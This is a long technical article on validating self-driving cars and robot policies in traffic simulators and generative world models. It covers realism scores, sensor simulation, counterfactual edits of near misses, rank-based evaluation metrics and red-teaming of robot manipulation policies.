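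| | Reality | Calibrated simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Entering drivers who fail to yield | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Such cases in which a human driver avoids the crash | 90% | 95% |
| Crashes between human drivers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Near misses for each crash | 9 | 19 |
| Crashes for a self-driving car that avoids 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 |

The simulation reproduces the human crash rate exactly, but it gives the self-driving car twice its true crash rate. The opposite error would make the car look safer than it is. Near misses reveal the problem in this example, so the near-miss results for NeuralNDE are stronger evidence than its crash rate. However, real near misses are harder to count. Li and colleagues point out that there is no agreed threshold for a dangerous time to collision, except when it is very short, and that the relation between near misses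 and crashes varies with the setting.

How much such errors matter depends on the car. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in the Mcity simulation, using adversarial traffic to speed up the test. They estimated 3.01 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. An error of a factor of two wouldn't change the conclusion that this system is less safe than a human driver, but it could easily change the conclusion for a much better car. The tests didn't need an accurate crash rate to expose a fault that made the car stop and stay stuck at a small roundabout when another vehicle edged into its path. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

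Other researchers have tried to get realistic crash rates by changing the shape of the distribution used to model driving behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares a bell curve, the kind NeuralNDE uses, with a power law, which makes extreme behaviour much more common. In simulation, the bell curve produced significantly too few crashes, while the power law's crash rate did not differ significantly from the real one. If the power law was fitted only to ordinary driving, this match is stronger evidence than one obtained by calibrating the model to real crash rates. The generator in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) takes the real frequencies of crash types as an input, so its agreement with those frequencies is partly built in.

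### What a realism score measures

Most developers of learned traffic agents don't compare them with accident records. A common test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which started in 2023. Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains the scoring. For each road user, the software builds histograms of simulated values such as speed, acceleration and distance to other road users, and looks up how probable the recorded values are. For example, if a quarter of the simulated speeds fall into the same bin as the recorded speed, that speed has a likelihood of 0.25. Other measures cover collisions, leaving the road and running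 red lights. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a leading model, and 0.3985 for a baseline in which every road user moves at a constant velocity. The score therefore separates plausible traffic from crude traffic, but it is less useful for comparing good models. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that collisions and leaving the road account for half of the score. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, nearly always because of labelling errors. Cornelisse scored an otherwise exact copy of the recordings with these events removed. The copy got only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Part of a high score may therefore come from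 reproducing errors in the data.

The score also doesn't show whether crashes are as rare as they should be. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.07 miles in eight seconds, so at 10^-6 crashes per mile it would crash in about one rollout in 15 million. If a model made it crash once in 10,000 rollouts, it would crash far too often, but 32 rollouts would almost never be enough to detect this.

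In practice, many learned agents crash much more often than that. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared SMART agents, which learn by imitating recordings, with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves (self-play). When the same model controlled everyone in the scene, SMART agents trained on 52 days of human driving collided within nine seconds in 6.1% of cases. At 30 miles an hour, that would be nearly one crash per mile. The self-play agents, trained with 30 minutes of human data, collided in 0.2% of cases.

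Neither imitation agents nor self-play agents produce a realistic crash rate by themselves. Imitation agents need something like NeuralNDE's critic to remove the excess collisions. The self-play agents received a penalty for every collision during training, so their crash rate reflects how well they learned to avoid the penalty. That training doesn't teach them to be distracted, for example by a phone, as often as people are.

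Developers have also begun to train agents directly on the benchmark score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the training reward, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the agents are realistic in other respects. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official score covers only some of the road users in each scene, and also reports how often abnormal events occur among all the moving ones. These rates are closer to what a safety test needs, but checking them against real crash rates would require far longer simulations.

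### How people drive near a self-driving car

Using any of these models to test a car means assuming that people will treat it much as they treated the vehicles in the recordings. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car, and that NeuralNDE may need further work to account for this.

There is some evidence that people drive differently around self-driving cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which participants accepted smaller gaps around a self-driving car and followed it more closely. Soni and colleagues thought the participants were exploiting its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues, using Waymo's recordings, also found that people left a shorter time gap when following a self-driving car. The effect may depend on whether drivers know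 that the car is self-driving. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a study in which people reacted differently only when they could recognise the self-driving car by sight.

At the roundabout, a model trained on human traffic might therefore simulate entering drivers who wait when real drivers would pull out in front of a robotaxi. The test would contain too few close encounters, and the car would probably look safer than it is. Recordings made by self-driving cars capture some of this behaviour, but people also respond to how a particular car drives. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), a driving-simulator study, found that people accelerated differently depending on whether the self-driving car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. Data collected around a cautious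 version of the software may therefore poorly predict how people will respond to a bolder one.

People may also change their behaviour as they gain experience with self-driving cars. In a game-theoretic analysis reviewed in the cut-in study, Millard-Ball argued that if self-driving cars always yield, other road users will learn to always take the gap. If so, a model that was accurate before a fleet's release could be too optimistic once the cars become more common, even if their software stayed the same.

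## Generating what a vehicle's sensors would record

Traffic models such as NeuralNDE output positions and headings. This is enough to test planning software that takes a list of nearby objects as input, but a car on a real road has to produce that list from sensor data. The data comes from cameras and often lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines camera, lidar and radar readings to find the objects around the car.

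Suppose rain on a car's camera housing hides an approaching motorcycle for a second at a roundabout. A simulator that passes exact positions to the planner cannot reproduce crashes caused by the car failing to detect the motorcycle, however accurately it models traffic. Testers could add random errors to the positions, but they would need to know how often the car fails to detect motorcycles in rain and for how long, which is part of what they want the test to measure.

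Some driving systems use a single network to turn raw sensor readings into driving actions, so a simulator cannot give them object positions in place of sensor data. Waymo's system produces explicit objects, which Waymo uses for efficient simulation on a very large scale. Developers of such a system can run many tests without images and simulate sensor data only when perception matters.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

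One way to simulate sensors is to rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions and render it from wherever the simulated car goes. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, use it to turn logged failures into simulations. Each ellipsoid has a centre, an orientation q, three widths s, an opacity, and a colour that varies with the viewing angle. The covariance matrix

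Σ = R(q) diag(s)² R(q)ᵀ

gives its shape, where R(q) is the rotation matrix for q. The renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the camera image and blends them from front to back. If the ellipsoids covering a pixel have colours c_1, c_2, … and opacities α_1, α_2, … there, the pixel's colour is

c_1 α_1 + c_2 α_2 (1 − α_1) + c_3 α_3 (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) + …

Fitting adjusts all these numbers until the rendered scene reproduces the recorded images and lidar points. World Engine fits moving objects separately from the background, so engineers can move or remove a vehicle without changing the street behind it.

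The recording constrains only the parts of the scene that the sensors captured. If the recorded car drove straight past a side road and the software under test turns into it, there may be hardly any images to fit the ellipsoids to there. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists the typical results as blur, missing regions, ghosting and shapes floating in the air. Even a smaller departure from the recorded route can expose the unrecorded side of a parked van. World Engine fills in the unseen sides of vehicles with a separate tool called Asset Harvester, according to *Making the World React Realistically* (2026).

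These faults can distort a safety test in either direction. A floating shape might trigger emergency braking that would never happen on the road, and a car could pass a test it should fail because a cyclist is missing from the scene. The faults are worst when the car leaves the recorded path, as it does when it swerves to avoid a collision.

A generative model produces new images from patterns it learned in other recordings, so it can show a side road that nobody filmed. The images should look like a side road, but they won't match the real one, and any van parked there is made up. They are acceptable for testing how a car handles side roads in general, but not for finding out whether turning onto that road would have been safe on the day of the recording.

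Developers can also combine the two methods. NVIDIA trained a version of its generative model, OmniDreams, to repair damaged reconstructions. This version starts from the damaged image instead of random noise, which helps preserve the layout of the scene. The repair is still a guess where the reconstruction contained nothing.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model for testing its driving software. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Those videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar readings for its own sensors along with the camera images. Google DeepMind has since introduced a successor, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes as having advanced physics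 and natural human motion.

Engineers can control the Waymo World Model through driving actions, scene layout and language. Driving actions let them rerun a recorded drive along a different route, for example to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. They can change the layout to alter the roads, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users. A written prompt can change the weather or time of day, or create an entire scene. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar data as Waymo's software evades a vehicle going the wrong way.

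The model can also convert video from a phone or dashcam into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic and factual kind of simulation, because it starts from real footage. But an ordinary camera doesn't measure depth, and a dashcam usually faces only one way, so the model has to generate the lidar points and anything that only a Waymo car's other cameras would have captured.

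Long simulations take more computation, and their quality is harder to keep stable. Waymo has a more efficient version of its model for them, which it demonstrates with simulations of busy streets and a freeway.

The announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the model's output matches reality. Waymo could, for example, regenerate a few thousand recorded drives and publish how often its software brakes at the same moment in the original and regenerated versions. It may have done such comparisons internally. The announcement also mentions only camera and lidar data as sensor outputs of the model, although Waymo's driving system uses radar too.

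### Making other vehicles react

A simulator that generates realistic images may still simulate traffic unrealistically. *ReactDrive* (2026) points out that other road users' responses can directly determine whether a manoeuvre is safe. Depending on the simulator, those responses come from a recording, a separate traffic model or the model that generates the images.

OmniDreams, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, generates camera images but leaves the traffic to other software. It starts from a single camera image. At each step, it also receives

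- a text prompt describing the weather and light
- a simple drawing of the scene from each camera's position, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians
- a memory of the frames generated so far.

NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. A separate simulator, AlpaSim, updates the drawing after each action by the car under test.

If the other vehicles' boxes follow a recording, the test has the same weakness as log replay, even if the video looks realistic, because those vehicles don't react to the one being tested. A traffic model can move the boxes instead, but the test is then limited by how accurate that model is.

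OmniDreams also generates several frames at a time. Its four-camera version produces 16 per step, or about half a second of video at 30 frames a second. AlpaSim commits every vehicle to a path for the whole step. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 7 metres before its software can respond to anything that first appears in those frames. This delay could cause simulated collisions that a real car would avoid.

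NVIDIA ran existing vehicle and lane detectors on the images to check that the images follow the drawings. The real-time model scored 0.828 for lane detection on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.823 for a slower version that generates whole clips. This shows that lanes appear roughly where they should. A test of perception also requires the detectors to make the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones, and the comparison can't show this because it has no score for the same detectors on real video.

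Image quality declines during a run. Over a 20-second run, a standard measure of how much generated video differs from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. NVIDIA still found the quality decent after several minutes.

NVIDIA's most safety-relevant test compared four driving policies in 501 scenes. NVIDIA ran each policy with images from OmniDreams and again with images from NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator, keeping the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by overall incident rate. This is encouraging, but three of the four policies were the same system with four, two or one cameras, and an experienced engineer would probably have guessed their order. The test also didn't compare OmniDreams with real drives. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a strong substitute for reality near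 the recorded path. However, NuRec is a poor standard for judging OmniDreams far from that path, where OmniDreams should be most useful.

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, November 2026), from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, predicts the traffic itself. It generates two videos together, one from the car's front camera and one showing the scene from above in simple shapes. In the overhead view, vehicles that overlap in the camera view are separate, and a given number of pixels always represents the same distance. Each video has its own network, which can use information from the other video while removing noise from its own. The basic version requires only one camera image as input. Engineers can add a path for the tested car to follow.

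To apply that path, the software shifts and rotates the latest overhead frame as if only the tested car had moved. The model uses the result as a hint when predicting how everyone else moves. In the published examples, a following vehicle slows down after the tested car cuts in front of it, which a vehicle replayed from a recording would not do.

In the generated video, the tested car still doesn't go exactly where it should. Its positions estimated from that video differed from those estimated from the matching real video by an average of 3.83 metres in one dataset and 3.42 metres in another. A version of OmniDreams that received only the tested car's path had errors of 5.88 and 5.38 metres. Part of the difference may come from estimating positions from video, but an error of even one metre can make a near miss look like a collision.

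Seo and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from OmniDreams, in which the tested car departed from its recorded path. For this test, both models received the same road map. Participants found the other vehicles more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and in OmniDreams in 24%, with the rest tied. They criticized BirdDreams for missing reactions in 11% of comparisons and OmniDreams in 19%.

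With the same starting image, map and path, some random seeds led to a collision and others didn't. Estimating a failure rate requires this variety, but collisions must also occur as often as they would in reality, and people comparing pairs of videos can't judge that.

Small visual details affect interactions too. *Making the World React Realistically* notes that existing methods fail to generate realistic signal lights on vehicles. At the roundabout, an entering driver uses a circulating car's indicator to judge whether that car is about to leave. If the generated indicator is missing or wrong, the driving software may be reacting sensibly to false information.

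### GAIA-3, Apollo World and World Engine

Wayve, a British self-driving company, released GAIA-3 in December 2025. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the video that the earlier model generated by specifying the tested car's motion, the arrangement of other road users, the weather and the road layout.

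GAIA-3 adds tests that create dangerous variations of a scene, vary its appearance in a controlled way, or show it as a different vehicle's cameras would record it. According to Wayve, early studies found that simulated results closely mirror real driving and that the number of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. The announcement includes no figure for how closely the results match and no rejection rates, so the fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. Wayve is also involved in DriveSafeSim, a UK project to validate such models for safety evaluation. Wayve's newer GAIA-4, from August 2026, can keep most of a scene as recorded while selected road users react to the tested car, as Seo and colleagues describe.

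The Chinese company Baidu presented Apollo World, a simulator for its robotaxis, on November 3, 2026. The simulator takes steering, throttle and brake commands and returns camera images and lidar points, according to the technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026). Simulated vehicles and pedestrians are agents with their own goals, and engineers can make the traffic denser or more aggressive. Simulations can cover a whole robotaxi trip, from pickup to drop-off.

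Under Baidu's criteria for a driving world model, causality and interactivity are essential, while physical accuracy, persistence and real-time speed are additional strengths. For safety testing, physical accuracy is essential too. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², but about 18 metres at 5 m/s². A simulator that overestimates the grip of a wet road by that much could show a car stopping safely when a real one would crash.

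Industry analysts estimate that Apollo World can simulate 100,000 kilometres a day, roughly what a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. Simulating the 10^8 miles needed to measure a human-level crash rate to within 10% would take more than four years at that speed. So even a perfectly accurate simulator would need a way to focus on dangerous situations if it ran no faster.

World Engine builds its simulations from a driving policy's failures. Li and colleagues let the policy plan its way through recorded scenes and flag those in which it hits something or leaves the road. They rebuild these scenes with Gaussian splatting, and a diffusion model generates many variations of the traffic. This traffic reacts to the tested car, and engineers can steer it towards a sudden lane change or a near-collision. The policy practises in these simulations and receives rewards for safe, smooth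 driving. The recorded traffic used to find the failures can't react to the car, so some flagged collisions may be ones that a real driver would have prevented.

The practice reduced collisions by up to 45.5% for a production driving system trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings, when tested on an industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenarios. *World Engine* also reports a 200-kilometre road test in which no human had to take over, though a drive that short is weak evidence of safety. The simulated result is much stronger evidence that the system improved, but only to the extent that the simulator's collisions resemble real ones.

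### Changing one thing in a near miss

Suppose a self-driving car has recorded a near miss at a roundabout. The car pulled in, and a driver approaching the next entrance at 20 miles an hour braked and stopped 1.2 metres short of the car's path. The engineers want to know what would have happened if that driver had braked half a second later.

The road, the rain, the software version, the other driver's braking force and everything that happened before that driver braked stay the same. In the extra half second before braking, the other vehicle covers about 4.5 metres, so it now stops more than 3 metres into the tested car's path. Whether they collide now also depends on the tested car, which may brake or get clear in time.

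The recording doesn't contain sensor data for this version of events, so the world model has to generate the closer view of the other vehicle, the lidar points on its bonnet, the movement of the raindrops and the reaction of anyone driving behind. If the engineers run 100 simulations with different random seeds and 12 end in a collision, they can estimate that this software would crash about 12% of the time in this scene, given a driver who brakes that late. That estimate depends on what the model generated, and it isn't a crash rate for roundabouts. If one driver in 1,000 brakes that late in such encounters, this cause adds 0.00012 collisions per encounter. If one in 100 does, it adds ten times as many. Recordings of many drivers could show how often drivers brake that late, which more simulations of this scene could not.

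Other changes to the same recording answer different questions.

| Change | Held fixed | Supplied by the model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested car waits instead of pulling in | Everything before the decision | The other driver's response and all later sensor data | Would waiting have been safer? |
| Snow replaces rain | Everyone's movements | The appearance of the snow | Can the software still find the other vehicle? |
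| The cameras sit higher | The scene and everyone's movements | The view from the new position | Would the software work on a taller vehicle? |

The first change can lose information about the recorded driver, who braked promptly and so was probably paying attention. A model that receives only the frames before the decision doesn't have this information and may simulate a driver who is looking at a phone. Its output applies to drivers who look similar up to that moment, which is usually what safety testing requires, but it doesn't reconstruct what the recorded driver would have done.

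The second change is also limited, because in OmniDreams the text prompt changes only the road's appearance, while separate software handles the physics. Unless the engineers also reduce the tyres' grip and make the other drivers more cautious, the cars will drive through the snow as if the road were only wet.

Developers are automating such edits. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a report of a failure in the fleet, finds matching recordings, and adds something like a hidden pedestrian or an aggressive driver to them. The agent checks that the new movements are physically plausible before the model generates images for seven cameras. This check can rule out a car that turns impossibly sharply, but a movement that passes may still be one that hardly any driver would make.

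### Events that no fleet has recorded

An edited near miss stays close to a real event. Waymo's demonstrations depart further from recorded events, showing a tornado, a flooded street full of floating furniture, and an elephant on the road. Waymo contrasts its approach with the usual practice of training a simulator only on a company's own road recordings, from which the simulator can learn little about events the company's cars have never encountered.

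Pretraining on general video helps because the model can learn different parts of a scene from different sources, such as how an elephant walks from wildlife footage and how a street looks from a moving car from driving footage. Further training then teaches the model to generate what the car's sensors would record. The camera images of an elephant are well grounded because people have filmed many elephants. The lidar readings are more speculative because the model has to extrapolate from cars and pedestrians to an animal that the company's lidar has probably never scanned.

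OmniDreams often produced faulty video when NVIDIA's researchers added an unusual object to the first image, because the drawing of the scene contained no box for it. They trained another version with some boxes for moving objects randomly removed, so that it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. Unusual animals and other rare obstacles moved more naturally in this version.

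These scenes can expose faults, for example if the software mistakes floodwater for a dry road. But they carry no information about how often the event happens. If k stands for a type of event, such as meeting an elephant, and the types don't overlap, the failure probability is

μ = Σ_k P(k) × P(failure | k)

A world model can help estimate how likely a car is to fail in a rare situation, but estimates of how often that situation occurs have to come from other sources, such as weather records or reports of escaped animals. The model generates an elephant whenever an engineer asks for one, and even without a prompt, its frequencies would partly reflect what people choose to film. Suppose the car fails in 20% of simulated elephant encounters. If it meets an elephant once in a billion miles, elephants add 2 × 10^-10 failures per mile. If it meets one every 10 million miles, perhaps near a wildlife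 reserve, they add 100 times as many.

The 20% is uncertain too, because it depends on which encounters the model generates. A car may cope with an elephant standing beside the road in daylight but fail when one crosses at night, so the estimate changes with the proportion of each.

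## Testing robot policies inside video world models

Real trials of a robot arm get the physics right, but they are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one robot policy in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, the million trials needed to measure a failure rate of 10^-4 to within 10% would take 40,000 hours. Someone also has to reset the objects after every trial, and the objects never end up in exactly the same place. Robot developers have therefore begun to run policies inside video world models, where every trial can start from the same image.

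### From one camera frame to a score

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup into a bowl. A person sets out the real cup and bowl, and each of the robot's cameras records one image. Everything after that is simulated:

1. The policy receives the images and the instruction, and returns a short sequence of actions, often about a second of movement.
2. The world model receives the recent images and those actions, and generates what the cameras would record while the arm carries them out.
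3. The policy receives the last generated images as its next observation and chooses its next actions.
4. The loop repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then judges whether the cup ended up in the bowl.

If o_t is the observation at step t, l is the instruction and the policy chooses H actions at a time, each round consists of two draws:

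(a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H}) ~ π(o_t, l)

(o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H}) ~ W(earlier frames, o_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H})

Here π is the policy and W is the world model. The estimated success rate is the share of rollouts that the judge counts as successes.

The world model has to supply every input that the policy expects. Many policies use a camera on the robot's wrist as well as fixed cameras. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that generating the wrist view too made contact much more realistic. Models that generate only one fixed view sometimes show an object snapping into the gripper before the gripper has touched it, partly because a single camera can't see everything that matters. Some policies also need the positions of the arm's joints, which can differ from the positions the policy commanded. For example, an arm that presses against a table stops short of where it was told to go. *ProWorld*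 (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained its model to predict the robot's joint positions along with the images.

The judge adds errors of its own. Suppose the policy fails in a share f of rollouts, and the judge overlooks a share m of the failures and mistakes a share a of the successes for failures. The measured failure rate is then

f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a

When f is small, the second term dominates. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge. On videos of a real robot, it correctly labelled 81% of the successes, so a was 0.19. With that judge, a policy that fails once in 1,000 attempts would appear to fail about 19% of the time. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reduces the judge's random errors by taking the majority of five judgments. If the five were independent, this would cut 19% to about 5%, but a misleading frame can easily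 cause the same error in all five.

### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

Quevedo and colleagues compared their world model with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for reality. They tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced some of the world model's training data, and then tested it again with random noise added to its actions. The first row of the table averages their results for OpenVLA over four groups of tasks.

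| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with a lot of noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated the original policy's performance and overestimated that of the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues report that it preserved rankings, which is true among the four task groups and among the three noise levels, the comparisons they made. But it scored the slightly noisy policy above the original, which was 58 points better in LIBERO. The difference between the two simulated scores is within the margin of error. The researchers think the model is more likely to wrongly predict success when it receives actions unlike those in its training data. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because a faulty policy often behaves in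 unfamiliar ways.

The published version of this work, *WorldGym* by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), tested policies built for real robots. Success rates in the world model correlated highly with real ones, and the model preserved the rankings across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. Checkpoints of the same policy probably behave more alike than OpenVLA does with and without noise, so this is an easier test.

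Ctrl-World was trained on about 95,600 recorded episodes, including about 19,000 failures. It can simulate more than 20 seconds, partly because it looks up earlier frames in which the arm was in a similar position. Guo and colleagues ran three publicly available policies in reality and in the model from the same starting observations. The model closely tracked how often each policy tried to follow the instruction, but it underestimated how often the policy succeeded. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to imprecise simulation of collisions, sliding and rotation. They also noticed that the model sometimes fails to reproduce a common behavior of real robots, trying again after a failed attempt.

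### Eight Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) checked a world model against more than 1,600 real trials. They made the model by further training Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. It takes the current images and the arm positions that the policy commands, and generates four camera views: one from above, one from the side and one from each wrist.

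Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on ALOHA 2, a two-armed tabletop robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers varied the objects' starting positions, the clutter and the backdrop. They also rephrased the instructions, added typing errors, translated them into another language and changed how specific they were. They tried each of the 80 resulting combinations of scene and instruction both in reality and in the model. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

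The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose almost linearly with the real ones but were too low. If each policy had one real trial per combination, a real success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the real trials can't reliably rank policies that are only a few points apart.

A world model that underestimates a policy's overall success rate can still miss real failures, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials. If the model turns 25 of those successes into failures and 5 of the 20 failures into successes, it predicts a success rate of 60% but misses a quarter of the real failures. Comparing the outcome of each real trial with the model's prediction for that trial would reveal this.

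### What rank violation and correlation measure

Choromanski and colleagues summarise agreement with two numbers. The Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the pairs of real and predicted rates follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect rising line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how badly the model misorders the policies. If policy i has a real success rate R_i, the violation for policies i and j is

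V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the model puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

For each policy, the tester takes the largest violation that involves it. The MMRV is the average of these values:

MMRV = (1/n) × [max_j V(1, j) + … + max_j V(n, j)]

Here is an example with three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
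| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The model correctly ranks A first but swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.1. The MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07, and r is about 0.65.

If the model had predicted success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every rate would be 0.3 too low, but the MMRV would be 0 and r would be 1. Predictions of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 would get the same perfect scores, although they imply that policy A fails 92% of the time instead of 20%. So neither measure can show that a predicted failure rate is right. Methods such as SureSim use real trials to correct the predicted rates.

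This also happens with real robots. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares simulated and real success at opening and closing drawers for a series of policies, from barely trained to fully trained.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Second | 63.0% | 55.6% |
| Third | 79.7% | 58.3% |
| Fully trained | 87.1% | 69.4% |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality, so the MMRV is 0, and r is about 0.99. But the errors range from 7 to 21 points, and the fully trained policy's simulated failure rate is more than twice the real one. Different starting scenes may explain some of the error, since the real figures come from separate trials.

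The MMRV has another weakness when policies are very reliable, because a violation can't exceed the difference between the real success rates. If one policy fails once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10,000, the MMRV is at most 0.0009, even if the model ranks them the wrong way round. A developer who relied on that nearly perfect score would release the policy that fails ten times as often. Replacing success rates in the formula with the logarithms of failure rates would make the mistake obvious.

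### Backgrounds, distractors and new objects

The Veo study also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image editor changed the robot's overhead view according to a written description, and another version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size
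- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

The researchers then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and tested five of the policies in them.

For the strongest policy, the model predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials supported this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. As before, the predicted success rates were too low. Because the MMRV was above zero, the predicted order was not perfect. If the model swapped only one pair, such as the two sizes of toy, their real success rates must have differed by about 12 percentage points. The correlation is limited evidence because it comes from only four data points. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation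 of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

Across the five policies, predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for the cloths and toys. Unfamiliar objects were less informative because every policy did badly with them, but the videos helped explain why. When told to put a pink brush into a bowl, the strongest policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana. Engineers can respond to a failure like this by collecting more training data, even if they don't know exactly how often it happens.

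### Red teaming with edited scenes

Red teaming is a deliberate search for situations that make a system behave unsafely. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots by editing images, without simulating any movement. The method alters lighting, object positions and other features of a scene, then uses an anomaly detector to measure how unusual the edited image is for a particular policy. Predicted success rates differed from the real ones by less than 0.19 on average, across twelve conditions and more than 500 real trials. The method can warn engineers that a policy will perform poorly in dim light, for example, but it doesn't show what the robot will do.

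Choromanski and colleagues used Veo to generate the robot's behaviour as well. They first created pairs of images and requests, and then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro keep only the pairs that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a hot object. Working out the safe action had to require both the image and the request. There also had to be some ambiguity, such as several bottles that "the bottle" could refer to, or some human involvement, such as a person within the robot's reach.

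The tests exclude requests that are dangerous however the robot carries them out, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without a simulation. In the remaining scenes, safety depends on how the policy moves the robot.

In one simulated scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" It reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot was told to close a laptop with a pair of scissors on it. It closed the laptop without removing the scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers restaged these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

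These confirmed cases show that the method can find real failures before anyone gets hurt, but engineers can't tell from them how many failures it missed. Suppose a policy would behave unsafely in 100 of 1,000 edited scenes, and the model predicts only 20 of those failures. Real trials could confirm all 20, even though the model missed the other 80. To estimate the number missed, engineers would also have to restage some of the scenes in which the model predicted safe behavior. If they picked 50 of those 980 scenes at random, they should find about four failures.

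Even a complete count would not give a failure rate for ordinary use. Gemini selected the scenes for being hazardous and ambiguous, so the mix differs from what a robot would meet in a kitchen or an office.

The simulator has other limits that affect both success rates and red teaming. Choromanski and colleagues report that it still simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects. In one example, a new object spontaneously appears while the gripper is handling another. An invented object could make a failed task look successful, or get in the way and cause a failure that wouldn't happen in reality. Eight-second episodes are long enough to show a robot touching a hand, but too short for many household tasks or for harm that develops slowly, such as plastic melting on a stove. The researchers describe consistent simulations of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

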